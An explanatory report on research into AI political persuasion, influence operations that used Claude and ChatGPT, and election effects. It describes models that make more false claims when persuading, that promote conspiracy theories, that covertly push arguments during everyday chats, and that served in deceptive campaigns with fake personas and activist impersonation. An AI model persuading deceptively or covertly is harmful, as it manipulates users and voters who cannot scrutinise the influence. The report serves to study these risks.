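Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues tabulate. Their preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reports nearly 77,000 participants, who were British adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research.

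Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a model that argued for a particular position, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations ran for 2 to 10 turns, and afterwards everyone rated the statements again. The researchers contacted some participants a month later to see how much of the change in their ratings remained.

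The control group matters because people often answer a question slightly differently the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 60 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The effect is then 9 points, not 10.

The first rating makes the estimate more precise because people's opinions usually differ much more than one conversation changes them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between people's first and second ratings, adjusting for the first multiplies the number of participants needed by $1-\rho^2$. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect requires about 3,500 people per group. With a correlation of 0.9, about 670 per group are enough. Laboratory trials with novices gain much less from this method because nearly all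 participants start with no skill to measure.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the last of the three experiments, the effects ranged from 8.6 points for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 points for a March 2025 version. The two versions were about the same size, so the 3.2-point gap probably comes from OpenAI's post-training, the later stage in which a developer adjusts how a model behaves. The gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power.

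The researchers also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Models given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But some models also made more false claims when given this instruction. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the facts instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

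This may be because models persuade by making many claims, and make more mistakes when they have to produce more of them. That is more likely than false claims being more persuasive than true ones, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

AI can also persuade people of false claims, at least on subjects they are unsure about. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. The instruction would probably limit persuasion less on tax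 policy, where either side can support its case with true facts.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In the standard experiment, a 10-point change in opinion looks the same whether the claims behind it were true or invented, so researchers also have to check the claims to tell the two apart.

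### Voters and candidates

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues used chatbots to try to change people's views of election candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland in 2025.

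PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects were about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew both candidates well.

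PCtipp's headline, which translates as "AI chatbots can strongly influence elections", is stronger than the experiment's results support. David Rand, one of the experiment's senior authors, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), he said that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they would vote if the election were that day. He added that voting intentions aren't the same as votes.

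Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in all three countries. Rand thinks the models probably reflect the material they learned from. This imbalance could matter if voters rely on chatbots, but the experiment measured only what chatbots said when researchers told them to support a candidate. They may answer ordinary questions differently.

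### AI against skilled human persuaders

Measuring uplift requires comparing AI with what a campaign would otherwise use, and there used to be much less evidence on that comparison. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven suitable studies, which together showed AI to be about as persuasive as people. The studies also measured different things. Some asked people how persuasive a message seemed, which may overstate how much it would change anyone's behaviour.

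Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much more skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), 19 professional canvassers, and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with more than 1,100 entrants. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. These groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI.

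The results depend heavily on what the AI is compared with. Most of the figures below come from the 2026 study, but the figure for a written message comes from the 2025 experiments.

| AI conversation compared with | AI's advantage |
|---|---|
| A chat about a non-political topic | about 13 points |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
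| Top performers in the tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| A 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 points |

The 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on AI conversations from three separate studies. When the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same study, the lead was 6.0 points. That comparison is closer to a proper randomised trial, so the 4.6-point estimate may be a little low.

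Conversation with a chatbot was 41% more persuasive than the written message for one model and 52% more for another. This implies that reading the one-page message moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation, with effects of 2.5 to 4 points for most types of message. The larger experiments are better evidence that conversation helps, but campaigns could get much of the benefit from written text, which they have been able to distribute for centuries.

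The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it for hours and studied its answers. The limits also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, they can't say how much each contributed.

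No individual debater, canvasser or member of the public clearly beat the AI, but the studies could have missed an exceptional persuader. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first study, and the main method of estimating individual ability pulls uncertain results towards the group's average.

The format may also have held the human persuaders back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them using AI, and the persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste, which would reduce the AI's advantage in the respect that seems to matter most. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to; a friend or a family doctor might do better.

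Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI gives uplift in persuasion. A campaign arguing with people by text would persuade them more effectively with one of these models than with a champion debater, if it could keep them reading.

### Petitions and donations

Changing a survey answer takes almost no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether people would also act in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

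The strategies that changed opinions most were no better at getting people to act. Telling the model to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which makes sense if the model mainly got them to act on their views.

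The researchers report no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour. They may be right, but the evidence is limited because they compared only 15 sets of conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Their advice to measure behaviour directly doesn't depend on the correlation being zero.

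The study with expert persuaders included a similar test with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the gap of nearly 15 pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. With the same gap, the AI would be about 11 times as effective at the lower figure and 2.3 times at the higher one. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also a small sacrifice, and the researchers make no claim about large or regular donations.

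### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month after the conversation. Rand told Vanguard that about half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the American election experiment.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to AI or expert humans 5 to 10 months earlier. About two-thirds of those from the opinion studies answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered the charity participants another pound, those who had talked to the AI showed no statistically significant increase in giving.

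The effect probably fades more slowly as time passes. If it lost 60% of what remained every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 15% was. This comparison is rough because it combines different models and issues, but it suggests that a conversation may leave a small, fairly lasting change in opinion after most of the initial effect has gone.

A larger share of the AI's effect than of the humans' remained at follow-up (14% against 5%), but this is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the upper end of the humans' interval, 1.9 points, is about a quarter of their original effect. No one in these follow-ups had talked to the AI about the issue weekly for a year, so the results don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

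### Paid attention and guessing the purpose

People who sign up for a paid study have agreed to discuss public policy at length with a chatbot, which most people rarely do. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that their participants could have left after two turns for the same fee, yet stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This is reasonable evidence that people found the conversations interesting once they had started, but not that they would have started without payment. The researchers call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck.

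The researchers also excluded people who wrote poor answers or seemed not to be paying attention. This is sensible for measuring how the arguments affect people who read them, but a campaign's audience also includes people who would close the window after the first message.

Participants may also work out what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match, which is known as a demand effect. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. A cooperative participant who has just heard several good arguments might move the slider a little without really changing their mind.

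Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please can't easily explain the follow-up results, because few people would remember ten months later which answer was supposed to please. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but the argument applies much less to the 11 points that had disappeared. Those could have been a real change that people later forgot, an attempt to be helpful, or some of each.

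The comparison with human persuaders addresses demand effects better, because participants had the same reasons to please the researchers whether they talked to a debater or a model, and nobody told them which it was. Demand effects could therefore exaggerate how much both changed opinions, but they wouldn't explain why the AI did better. The petitions and donations are also useful evidence because people had to give up their contact details or some money, although a participant might do so just to be agreeable.

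Knowing the purpose could instead make people more resistant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But in another experiment, described in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, about 2,500 people wrote about social issues with help from a biased AI, and warning them about the bias made no difference to its influence on their opinions. People may be more guarded in an argument than when they are using a tool to write. If so, experiments with open persuasion could miss some of AI's influence in everyday use.

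Most of these studies also come from overlapping teams. Hackenburg, Hewitt, Tappin and Summerfield worked on all three of the large British projects, and Rand was a senior author of the first of these and of the election study. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among the same number of independent studies. The researchers have published data that let others repeat the analysis of the expert study, but AISI's rules prevent them from sharing most of the conversations.

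### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

A field experiment, which measures real behaviour in an everyday setting, would avoid several of these problems. The petition and donation studies measured real behaviour, but in a paid survey. Randomised tests of AI persuasion in everyday settings are very rare, and the best-known attempt ended in scandal.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis, counts more than 1,500 comments from 34 accounts. The researchers inferred people's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the replies accordingly. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers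 checked the comments before posting them.

Many of the comments were written under invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

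The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended. They and many users objected to the deception and to the profiling of people who never agreed to take part. ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit* reports that the personalised arguments weren't in the ethics plan the university originally approved. The researchers acknowledged that the study was an unwelcome intrusion but argued that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

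Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university at first stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said its ethics committee had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding. The researchers decided not to publish.

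In a draft of their findings, the researchers claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users said that a comment had changed their view. This figure deserves little weight, and not only because it wasn't peer reviewed. The AI comments were compared with whatever other users happened to write, and those users may not have put in as much effort or answered similar posts. A false story about surviving an assault may also persuade people for reasons unrelated to the quality of an AI's arguments. People who post on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, so their reactions are a poor guide to how other people would respond.

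The draft also noted that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This finding is more useful because it suggests that AI-run accounts can go unnoticed for months, even in a forum where people are practised at arguing. But some users may have had suspicions that they didn't post.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reported a much more informative field experiment. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary version. The third also used the ordinary version, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

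Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. On a 100-point scale, if the standard deviation were 30 points, the effects would be about 1 and 11 points.

The openly persuasive conversation worked about as well as the conversations in the survey experiments, so the weak result for the first group probably wasn't due to an unpersuasive chatbot or unusually stubborn participants. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

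Some of the difference may come from timing, since the open conversation came at the end, whereas arguments from the first week had almost two months to fade. But timing can't explain most of the difference, because even if 60% of the open conversation's effect disappeared within a month, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, four times the effect of the quiet persuasion.

Chance could more easily explain the smaller estimate. With about 1,050 people in each group, the margin of error would be nearly 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's starting opinions. The true effect of the quiet persuasion could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

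The experiment also tests one kind of influence, where the company behind a chatbot, or someone who has tampered with it, slips arguments into everyday conversations. The effect depends on how often people bring up the subject. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails would give the chatbot few chances to discuss economic policy. A campaign that starts conversations, by text message for instance, could raise the subject itself but would have to persuade people to answer.

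Kalla's experiment also meets only half of the definition of a field experiment used for the petition and donation studies, since people used the chatbot over eight weeks but the outcome was still their opinion. The experiment remains the closest test so far of what happens when nobody has asked participants to listen to an argument.

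## From changed opinions to elections and influence campaigns

Before a campaign can change opinions as the experiments did, it has to find people who will listen. Those people then have to stay in the conversation, keep their new opinion until election day and act on it. Meanwhile, the campaign's opponents can use the same tools to win them back.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it, since voters must do the first before they can do the second. They point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly measured acceptance. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues for a stricter test of claims of influence, under which people's behaviour must differ from what it would otherwise have been. Counts of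 views and followers can suggest influence by that test but cannot establish it.

### From conversations to votes

Suppose an electorate of one million people chooses between two candidates, A and B, and everybody votes. A chatbot that supports A talks to 5% of them (50,000 people). Of these, 3% (1,500) switch from B to A, and half of the switches (750) last until election day. Each lasting switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so it moves the margin by two votes:

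$$\text{change in margin}=2\times 0.05\times 0.03\times 0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000=1{,}500\text{ votes}$$

This shift of 0.15 percentage points in the margin would change the winner only in an extremely close election. If 60% of people voted and the switchers were as likely to vote as anyone else, the margin would move by 900 votes, which is still 0.15% of the votes cast.

Doubling any one of the three percentages doubles the result, so the assumption with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

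| Assumption | Low value | Change in margin | High value | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who talk to the chatbot (5%) | 0.9% | 0.03 points | 20% | 0.60 points |
| Those who switch (3%) | 1% | 0.05 points | 10% | 0.50 points |
| Switches that last (50%) | 15% | 0.05 points | 100% | 0.30 points |

The low figure for reach comes from an advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta, the owner of Facebook, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Applying that figure to the whole electorate is generous, because it assumes that every voter sees the advertisement. The high figure comes from a survey by American political consultants, in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). A campaign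 could reach that many only if it could slant the chatbots people already use.

The other ranges come from the persuasion experiments. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion on a policy by about 1 percentage point, while about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed their stated vote after an open conversation. In the study with expert persuaders, about 15% of the effect on opinions remained after 5 to 10 months. Nearly all of the effect might last until the vote if people talked to the chatbot the night before.

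Reach varies most, by a factor of about 22. Wide reach can also make up for weak persuasion. If half the electorate used a slanted chatbot for everyday tasks, 1% of those users switched their vote and half of those switches lasted, the margin would move by 0.5 points, over three times as much as in the original example. Kalla's result is also consistent with no effect, but the companies that run popular chatbots would find an audience much more easily than a campaign would.

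The example also leaves out candidate B's response. If B's campaign had an equally persuasive chatbot and reached 4% of voters, the margin would move by only 0.03 points in A's favour. Two evenly matched campaigns could both spend heavily on AI without changing the margin.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading people with chatbots and with video advertisements. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher had much the same effect. In the other experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30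 to 60 seconds.

They then divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person:

| Method | Cost per viewer or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
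| Recruitment through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement would have 1% of the effect it had in their survey, where participants had to watch it, but that a real chatbot conversation would keep its full effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of the advertisement to about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would be cheaper only if advertisements kept less than about 2% of their effect.

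There are reasons to treat the two differently. People who type replies to a chatbot are paying at least some attention, and field studies often find that campaigning has almost no effect. But Chen and colleagues found that survey participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. The chatbot's effect should therefore probably be lower too, which would make the $48 to $74 range too low for the models they tested. Newer models might be more persuasive and so cost less per voter.

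These "persuaded voters" changed their view of a policy, which is easier to change than their choice of candidate. In the hypothetical election, 50,000 conversations at $2.39 to $3.68 each would cost about $120,000 to $184,000, or $159 to $245 for each of the 750 lasting switches.

Reaching enough people might be a bigger obstacle than money. At the response rate of 0.9%, a campaign would need about 5.7 million people to see its advertisement to get 50,000 conversations, but the electorate has only one million people. The survey site had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would produce 5,500 extra supporters nationwide.

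Chen and colleagues conclude that advertisements are much easier to scale. Their main figures don't clearly support this, since the video persuades 0.05% of its viewers and the Meta advertisement leads to a persuasive conversation for 0.04% of people who see it. With the experts' median estimate, however, the video would persuade 0.7% of viewers, which would give it a clear advantage.

### The Breakout Scale

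Campaigns that hide who is behind them, which investigators call influence operations, are harder to study because outsiders don't know exactly whom they reached or what their organisers hoped to achieve. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes two rival rallies that Russian trolls secretly organised in Houston in 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and an estimated 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The trolls might have considered this outcome a success or a disappointment.

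Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, argues that outside investigators can't practically measure changes in opinion while an operation is running. They can see whether its content spreads from the community where it first appeared to new ones, which he calls a breakout. His scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the content spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout |
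| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeated it |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence |

Nimmo warns that a higher category means more *potential* impact. A politician, for example, might repeat a false story in a debate and persuade nobody. Category Six is a particularly odd measure of reach, because a call for violence qualifies even if hardly anyone reads it.

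The scale doesn't rely on raw totals, which can be very misleading. For instance, news outlets reported that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen posts from a Russian troll factory between 2015 and 2017. Nimmo points out that this figure shows the operation was big but doesn't measure its effect.

### Influence operations that used Claude

Anthropic described nine influence cases in September 2026 and rated eight of them on this scale.

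| Operation | Rating | What Anthropic found about its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Four | daily broadcasts on an FM radio station; local news outlets carried it |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three | sympathetic channels shared the content on several platforms |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Three | matching videos on several channels, but no evidence of a wider audience |
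| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three | about 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Two | at least 8,913 articles, most with little observable engagement |
| A commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Two | about 1,000 fake accounts, with no evidence of a breakout |
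| An exiled Iranian opposition group | Two | its own media and supporting accounts |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | One | no spread beyond a closed network on one platform |
| Russian state media | none | one matching post had about 2,000 views; other text went on air |

Some of these ratings look too high. Anthropic put the Bangladesh operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they spread further, which makes the operation Category Two by Nimmo's definition. Anthropic also mentions several platforms but no breakout when it explains its rating of the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood.

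Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement, partly because Anthropic sometimes banned the accounts before the operation had built an audience. Researchers therefore can't tell from these cases how far the operations would have spread if nobody had stopped them. Once the content leaves Claude, Anthropic has to look for it on other platforms or rely on outside researchers.

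Even when investigators find large numbers of views and likes, the audience may be fake. The operators of the Malaysian platform had a dashboard that recorded millions of views and likes for one government official. The dashboard also let them set how many artificial views a person received, and they requested a million for the prime minister.

The widest genuine reach came through state media, which supplied an existing audience. Other investigators had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the radio station in the Central African Republic in 2017, before Claude existed. Claude wrote scripts and posts for the station, as well as contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia, which probably saved the operators a lot of work.

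### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence that distribution matters. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. This was a single batch of tweets with different texts, not a controlled experiment, but the accounts are a much likelier explanation than the writing for a difference that large.

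OpenAI rated the Rybar operation at the top of Category Three and gave a higher rating, low Category Four, to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. That campaign had placed some articles on regional news sites, while OpenAI found no mainstream coverage of Rybar's content. However, the campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, while Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, so Rybar probably reached far more people despite its lower rating.

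Another operation in Category Four published articles on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a similar Iranian effort. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets. Some outlets published them. AI may be particularly useful for placing fake stories, because an editor who needs articles can give a fake reporter an audience that a new social media account would take years to build.

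Most of the other cases reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute. Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The campaigns got little or no engagement, and OpenAI rated them Category One. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate, but its low rating doesn't exaggerate the threat.

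ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the user later asked it to edit a report on what seemed to be the same operation. The images and videos OpenAI found had almost no audience, and the most viewed image on one art-sharing site had 108 views. Takaichi later won a landslide, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The tiny audience is better evidence that the campaign failed than the election result, because she could have won a landslide even if the campaign had taken some votes from her.

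### Influence without a large audience

The Breakout Scale works poorly for operations that need to persuade only a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers conversations between one person and an AI, and fake accounts that gradually become part of a community.

In the Iranian opposition case, the operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts didn't know they were talking to an impersonator. An operation like this could endanger someone even if it stayed in Category Two.

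The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates also wrote testimony for two people to give to a small number of diplomats and officials at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's account of the outcome is inconsistent. It describes the testimony as "delivered" in its summary of trends, but writes in the case study that it can't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

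According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts had warned of a flood of deepfakes. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 attempts to use its models to influence elections around the world, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*. These included an Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments about the American election.

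That report was evidence of attempted misuse. Lin and colleagues' experiment before the vote measured only what Americans said in a survey. The election was also a weak test of AI advertising, because campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements.

They spent far more before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements and more than $187 million in spending, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". El-Sayed won, and the Democrats won nationally by a landslide that many polls had predicted.

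KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of spending on these advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The headline is based on the judgement of analysts and strategists, who thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to work. They may be right, but nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the advertisements, which could have won some votes in a bad year for Republicans or put some voters off.

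We also learn little about persuasive chatbots from these advertisements, because an AI-made campaign video still gives everyone the same message and can't answer a voter's objections.

Foreign operations seem to have had little effect on the midterms, mainly because they struggled to find an audience. CNA reports that American intelligence agencies found influence attempts by Russia, Iran and others, which appeared minimal overall. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, cautioned that some attempts may not have come to light yet.

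In the consultants' survey, about two in five voters had already received election details through an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, writes that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories but that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video. The study didn't test whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's vote.

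No published study appears to show that AI persuasion changed an election result, although with so many elections, a local study could easily go unnoticed. An effect as small as the one in the invented election would be nearly impossible to detect. Candidate A's share of the vote rose by 0.075 points, which moved the margin by 0.15 points. Even if researchers could see every ballot and randomly choose which voters the campaign could approach, they would need about 7 million voters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise in vote share, and the whole electorate has only one million.

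A trial limited to people willing to talk to the chatbot would be far easier. Among them, A's share rises by 1.5 points, which researchers could detect with about 17,000 people per group, or fewer if they asked everyone beforehand how they planned to vote. Because ballots are secret, the researchers would still have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted.

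## What causes the differences in evidence

A chatbot's effect on an election is hard to measure because so many other things influence how people vote, and there are hardly any biological attacks in which to measure AI's effect. Cyberattacks that use AI are common enough for companies to publish new cases several times a year.

Five causes explain most of these differences:

1. how often the harm happens
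2. whether researchers can test the harmful act itself
3. whether success has a clear measure that is close to the harm
4. who holds the data and may publish it
5. how fast researchers can repeat a study when the models change

Most causes of the differences in evidence have little to do with how dangerous AI is. Even how often a harm occurs is a poor guide to danger, because a very rare harm can be enormous.

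### How often the harm happens

Suppose that polluted water kills 1,000 people in a country every year. The country also has a dam with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing a million people. Expected deaths (the chance of the event multiplied by the deaths it would cause) are 1,000 a year in both cases. But the chance of seeing the dam burst at least once in ten years is only

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10}\approx 0.01$$

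Someone who kept records for ten years would count 10,000 deaths from the water and have a 99% chance of counting none from the dam. They would have to wait nearly 700 years for an even chance of seeing the dam burst.

Ten years without a burst also rule out very little. *Missing data as data* explains a shortcut called the rule of three: if an event never occurs in $n$ observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about $3/n$. The shortcut is rough when $n$ is small, but an exact calculation for ten years gives an upper limit of 26% a year. The same record is therefore compatible with a dam that almost never bursts and with one that would be expected to kill an average of 260,000 people a year.

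The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same calculation, nine safe flights are compatible with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight.

The historical record of biological attacks is similarly thin. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 analysis that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Only one of them, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone.

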